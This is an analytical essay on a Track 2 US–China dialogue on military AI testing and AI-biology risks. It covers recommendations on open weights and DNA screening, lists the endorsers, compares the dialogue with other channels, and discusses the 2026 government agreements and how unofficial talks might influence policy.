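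INHR is most hesitant about open weights, the public release of the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back once they are public. INHR asks governments to weigh the benefits and risks of different ways of releasing models, and to consider when regulation might be appropriate. Its one concrete example is limiting access to the weights of "certain AI models" trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. It doesn't say which data are sensitive or how much of it would justify a limit.

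#### DNA synthesis and contact points

The third group, numbers 12 to 16, deals with national policy, and its most practical measure is screening DNA orders. An AI-designed molecule can do harm only if somebody makes it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. INHR recommends screening policies for those companies, their customers and the makers of desktop machines that would let a laboratory print its own DNA. These policies could include checking customers' identities and the sequences they order.

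Including desktop machines closes an obvious loophole. But INHR doesn't define a dangerous sequence, and AI makes that harder to do. Screening has traditionally meant comparing an order with known threats, so a new design that works like a known toxin without closely resembling it might get through.

Two recommendations are for national contact points. One office would link a country's security, disease-control and AI bodies, and the other would deal with foreign governments. The wording is so similar that a single office could probably do both jobs. This is a modest, inexpensive step that could save a lot of time in an emergency.

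The other international recommendations are more familiar. INHR wants governments to share information about threats, keep discussing possible agreements and strengthen the convention that bans biological weapons. It suggests considering a mechanism to give the convention's member states scientific advice on AI and other new technologies.

#### The endorsers

| Base | Endorsing organisation, December 2025 |
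|---|---|
| China | Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy; Horizon Insights Center; Photosynthesis and Environment Laboratory, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| China and Singapore | Concordia AI |
| United States | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; Council on Strategic Risks; Sentinel Bio |
| United States and Switzerland | INHR Geneva |
| Switzerland | International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science |
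| Guinea and Switzerland | CECIDE |
| India | United Service Institution of India |
| Russia | St Petersburg State University |
| Poland | Alethia |
| United Kingdom | Ailurus |

INHR is one of the 14 endorsers of its own work. None of the other 13 is a government ministry or a leading AI developer, and only one laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed, not the academy as a whole. The endorsements are still better evidence of Chinese support than anything in the testing document, because identifiable institutions signed a text that includes DNA screening and limits on open models as possible measures.

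The list of endorsers has since changed. An undated version from INHR has the same 20 recommendations and lists 15 endorsers. It is probably later, since it corrects a stray comma in recommendation 12. Pour Demain (Belgium and Switzerland) and AI Safety Asia (Hong Kong) have joined. St Petersburg State University is no longer listed, which leaves no Russian endorser, and INHR doesn't explain why. The dialogue seems to have produced no new text in 2026, although the 2025 grant from Founders Pledge also covers AI agents and AGI.

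### How specific the texts are

The word "must" appears in six of the 22 practices in the full text of the testing document, and all six concern the work of developers and testers. It appears in none of the seven practices for governments, and in five of those the group asks governments to "consider" something. The experts were therefore much firmer about engineering that a competent military would want anyway than about anything one country might owe another.

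The AIxBio text is even looser. Its endorsers recommend only that governments "consider" the listed measures, so even INHR's call for governments to "require" regular safety evaluations is a suggestion. The contact points and the screening policy are the easiest to check, because a country either has them or doesn't. The only way to check whether a government had followed the recommendation on open weights would be to ask whether it had considered the matter.

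CIGI argues that international norms work best when states can adopt, verify and enforce them. Adoption should be fairly easy here, partly because the wording requires so little of states. That creates a risk of what CIGI calls "norm signalling", in which a state signs up for the sake of its reputation without changing its behaviour. Neither text contains any means of enforcement.

A military's test records would quickly show whether it had retested a drone before sending it north, but a rival government doesn't have those records. The practice on publication would therefore help most with verification. In it, the group asks states to release parts of their testing process, such as the criteria for deciding how rigorous a test should be and how serious an accident is, and the procedures for legal review. A government could publish all of these without describing any weapon. Blue-Land would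 then know that Green-Land had a rule about retesting, but not whether the drone over the patrol boat had ever passed a test.

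## How the channel compares with others, and whether it influenced governments

INHR's channel is one of many. Concordia AI, in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Counting all subjects, at least 40 dialogues were running between China and the United States alone. Concordia AI didn't name all eight AI dialogues, so it's unclear whether INHR's was among them, though it would have qualified.

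| Channel | Start | Hosts | Main subject | Members | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INHR/CNAS dialogue | 2018 | INHR and CNAS | Military AI; AIxBio | American and Chinese experts, plus experts from 11 other countries | 22 model practices; 20 AIxBio recommendations |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | October 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | AI in national security | American and Chinese experts | Three reports on AI terms; separate research reports from each side |
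| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | October 2023 | Leading AI scientists | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts | Joint declarations |
| China–Europe dialogue | 2024 | Tsinghua CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | AI and international security | Think tanks, universities, international organisations and technology companies | Summary of four meetings |
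| Institute for Security and Technology (IST) visit | April 2026 | None; the visitors spoke at Chinese forums | Loss of control over AI | Three American experts and the Chinese they met | The visitors' own account |

INHR's channel is the oldest of the five, if the starting date INHR gives is right. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue resembles it most. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) credits Fu Ying, a Chinese ambassador, and John Allen, a retired American commander, with launching that dialogue. The two teams met about twice a year in third countries, invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 rounds by June 2026.

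Both dialogues struggled with vocabulary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that for the first six terms in the glossary, the teams compared the two governments' definitions and didn't try to write shared ones. Xiao and Zhu report "consensus on 25 terms", but add that the sides still disagreed about where autonomy ends and intelligence begins, so part of the consensus may be about what they disagree on. A glossary like this helps diplomats read the other side's papers, but it doesn't explain how to test a drone, which the INHR/CNAS dialogue went on to attempt.

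IDAIS is further from INHR's work. Its conveners include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, two of the world's best-known computer scientists. Its first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024, produced declarations on dangers such as terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. A minister might pay attention to a warning from such prominent scientists, but a military test office couldn't do much with it.

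IST, an American nonprofit, is a newcomer. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes six days of speeches and private meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, about three weeks before Trump and Xi met there. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Beall was the first director of AI strategy at the Joint AI Center, which Shanahan ran, so this channel and INHR's both draw on a small group of former Pentagon officials.

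The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which produced the draft code of conduct, is also involved in the China–Europe talks. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an exercise in which a military AI misidentifies civilian ships and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it. This resembles the problem between Green-Land and Blue-Land. Either the problem is obvious to anyone who plays out an accident, or the Centre brought it from its earlier talks. The participants wanted militaries to slow AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to think, but their summary is much less detailed than the model practices.

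INHR's dialogue is therefore unusual in bringing third-country experts into a US–China discussion of weapons and in drafting detailed practices for those weapons. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop said this detail was the group's "comparative advantage", perhaps over every other dialogue. The published documents support that claim for weapons testing, but Brookings and Tsinghua may have given their governments equally detailed papers in private.

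Other dialogues also publish agreed texts. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), for example, comes from the eighth round of a dialogue that covers subjects such as semiconductors and includes people from industry.

The third-country experts are useful because India and the European countries will buy or build such weapons too, and a text that their experts helped write should be easier to take to the UN. But a Chinese or American expert may be less candid about a crisis between the two countries when experts of a dozen other nationalities are listening.

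### The official talks, 2023–2026

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus reports that the meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement. The Americans wanted to talk about managing risk, while the Chinese wanted looser limits on technology exports and proposed joint research. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic". He blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda.

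Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that nuclear weapons must always remain under human control, according to Sun Chenghao's chapter in Xiao and colleagues. But Xiao (2026) points out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that there were no more formal AI talks for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

Progress was faster after that. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that talks in New York in September produced a proposal for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of a round of trade consultations.

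Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But shortly afterwards, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on when the next exchange would take place. The White House promised it "by November" and China's State Council "in November".

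The two governments also used different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the State Council kept calling it AI. The earlier arguments over "system" and "platform" had involved a similar problem.

Ahead of the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the new dialogue would also let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement went further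 into military matters than his preview had suggested.

That would be a change for Beijing, which had declined to sign an earlier American-written declaration on responsible military AI that more than 50 other governments supported. But in one interview, Bessent first said that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" may start without a human. A single drone firing on a patrol boat without human involvement would break the first rule but might not break the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

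It is unclear whether the separate exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How unofficial talks could affect policy

Founders Pledge describes seven ways in which Track 2 talks might influence governments:

- Each side learns about the other's intentions and abilities, sometimes just from who attends and who defers to whom.
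- Experts solve detailed problems that diplomats have no time for, which Founders Pledge calls a "diplomatic subsidy".
- Participants become a pool of specialists whom governments can hire or consult.
- The talks supply official negotiators with ideas and people.
- Contact continues when a new government loses interest or official relations break down.
- Experts draw officials' attention to a danger they had overlooked.
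- People who know each other can pass messages in a crisis.

Its best historical example of problem-solving comes from Pugwash, a series of meetings between Western and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. The governments couldn't agree on how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, because the Soviet side wouldn't accept foreign inspectors. Pugwash participants suggested sealed seismic detectors that could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The governments never used the detectors, but two senior American officials credited the idea with helping to break the deadlock that preceded the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

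There is more recent but weaker evidence that dialogues can carry messages in a crisis. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020, parts of China's military feared an imminent American attack in the South China Sea. Chinese officials conveyed this fear through unofficial and semi-official dialogues, and Pentagon leaders then called their counterparts to reassure them. If the account is right, such dialogues can matter a great deal, but it comes from one anonymous source and doesn't identify the dialogues.

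Founders Pledge also cites a statistical study of conflict mediation, which found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompanied it. It rightly treats this as weak evidence. Mediators may prefer disputes that are easy to settle, and those disputes would then both attract more of each kind of effort and end well.

INHR can reasonably claim two of the seven routes. It has done detailed work that the governments hadn't done together, and it kept going when they stopped talking. The INHR/CNAS dialogue completed the model practices and the AIxBio recommendations between the governments' Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the restart of their talks in May 2026. The American team briefed the Pentagon, but nobody has said publicly what officials learned. Neither INHR nor its funder offers evidence that participants passed messages in a crisis, or that a government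 hired them for what they had learned in the dialogues.

### The claim about the 2023 summit

The boldest claim of influence comes from a participant in the Thailand meeting, who told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the November 2023 summit without Track 2 dialogues. The participant reasoned that AI is complicated, so officials needed to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders.

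That is plausible, and a former senior official would know how such agendas come together. But the participant spoke of "Track 2 dialogues" and didn't single out INHR's. By then, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been meeting for four years, partly to give the two governments the confidence to discuss these questions directly. IDAIS had held its first meeting the month before. An official who had heard about AI risks from all three couldn't easily say which one was decisive.

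The two governments also had their own reasons to discuss AI. ChatGPT had been out for a year, and both governments had just signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. AI might have reached the agenda anyway, and the unofficial talks may have affected how well the officials understood it. The participant had also spent years on this work and so had an interest in believing that it mattered.

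### Comparing the proposals with the 2026 agreements

The official steps of 2026 are a better test of influence, because INHR had published specific proposals by then. Three of those proposals overlap with what the governments have agreed or discussed.

INHR may have helped sustain interest in an incident channel, but it can't be credited as the only source of the idea. The model practices include a proposal that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents, and the AIxBio recommendations include contact points. But an "AI Incidents Hotline" was already a familiar enough idea in June 2024 that China-US Focus published doubts about its value, six months before the dialogue completed the model practices.

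The overlap on testing is partly only in wording, because the model practices are mostly about weapons, while Bessent was talking about advanced models before their release, which is closer to the AIxBio text. Others had recommended much the same thing. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that the governments discuss how to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities.

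Brookings has a stronger claim than INHR to have influenced governments on human control. Its teams said in early 2024 that they agreed humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding that November. Both teams were reporting to their governments, and nothing in INHR's record matches an official agreement so closely. But the principle is simple enough that officials could have thought of it themselves.

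The overlap between the model practices and the Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook doesn't show that INHR influenced the guidebook, because any competent tester would list the same problems. A government text that repeated an unusual phrase or procedure from INHR's documents would be much better evidence. The September announcements, as ChinaTechNews quotes them, don't mention any unofficial dialogue.

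### Whether official talks make unofficial ones less useful

One could argue that the experts should step back now that the governments are talking. Founders Pledge warns that badly run unofficial talks can interfere with official ones. A Chinese official might, for instance, mistake a retired general's suggestion for an American offer. Official talks may also provide some of the information that the experts now gather. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

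People who take part in unofficial talks mostly argue the opposite, as one would expect. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, say that Track 2 talks can push official ones to go deeper. R. David Edelman, another former official in the Brookings dialogue, makes a more practical argument in *From Geneva* that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore the options. Governments can also deny any connection with an idea that turns out badly.

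The 2024 Geneva meeting supports Edelman's point. If Hass is right that it failed because the two sides had different agendas in mind, somebody needed to find that out beforehand, and experts could have done so with little effort.

The case is strongest for military AI. The Shenzhen agreement does not define a "major" operation or what a human has to do to count as involved, so an officer with four seconds to approve a target chosen by software could count. Sun suggests that the governments deepen their shared principles before rushing into detailed military talks, and that experts start working out which other strategic weapons the nuclear principle should cover. INHR's group has the right experience for this because it has already moved from principles to procedures once.

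INHR may not have the right contacts. The American team's known meetings were with the Pentagon, but the Treasury Secretary has been the public face of the new dialogue, and the September talks took place alongside trade negotiations. Good advice about weapons testing could easily reach officials who aren't taking part in the talks. INHR has less to add on testing advanced civilian models, because the companies that build them know far more about them and the governments are already planning to exchange methods.

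### Who gets invited

The narrow range of participants in these dialogues is a long-standing complaint. Concordia AI found in 2024 that most were foreign-policy and military experts, with few academic scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Xu and Sun make the same criticism, and worry that such groups concentrate on geopolitics and neglect technical problems that scientists might be able to solve together.

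The complaint largely fits the military side of INHR's dialogue, where none of the publicly named participants is an engineer from a leading AI company. Military experience matters more for weapons than for chatbots, but the model practices also cover language models and systems that learn in the field. A few engineers might have pushed for firmer thresholds for both, though the delegations might have rejected a numerical threshold whoever proposed it.

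The AIxBio group does better, since several of its endorsers specialise in biosecurity and Concordia AI endorsed the recommendations. AI companies are still missing, though they would have to carry out much of what INHR recommends. Edelman observes that states do not have the monopoly on AI that they once had on nuclear weapons, so a conversation without companies leaves out some of the decision-makers.

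The military AI dialogues could include company engineers, since the China–Europe and digital economy dialogues both include industry. But these engineers have trade secrets to protect and a commercial interest in the rules, and they might be reluctant to discuss failures in front of a competitor.

### Coordinating the organisers

The many dialogues often overlap in participants and topics. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* reports that organisers have invited leading Chinese AI experts to several dialogues on similar topics, while other important subjects get no attention.

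Founders Pledge's remedy is a grant for the Conclave, a forum due to meet twice a year at the National Academies in Washington, which advise the US government on science. The forum would bring together organisers and funders of American dialogues with China, Russia and India, along with officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, to compare what they have heard, within each dialogue's confidentiality rules, and agree on who should cover what. Founders Pledge doesn't say whether INHR attends.

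INHR could gain a lot from the forum. It has almost no staff and can't keep track of dozens of other dialogues, and the forum might give it regular access to officials beyond the Pentagon.

But Beijing may see the Conclave differently, because its American organisers would pool what Chinese experts told them and discuss it with American security officials. Chinese participants already assume that their counterparts report back, but a standing forum would make the reporting more systematic, and some participants may say less as a result. The organisers could reduce that risk by telling Chinese participants exactly what they share.
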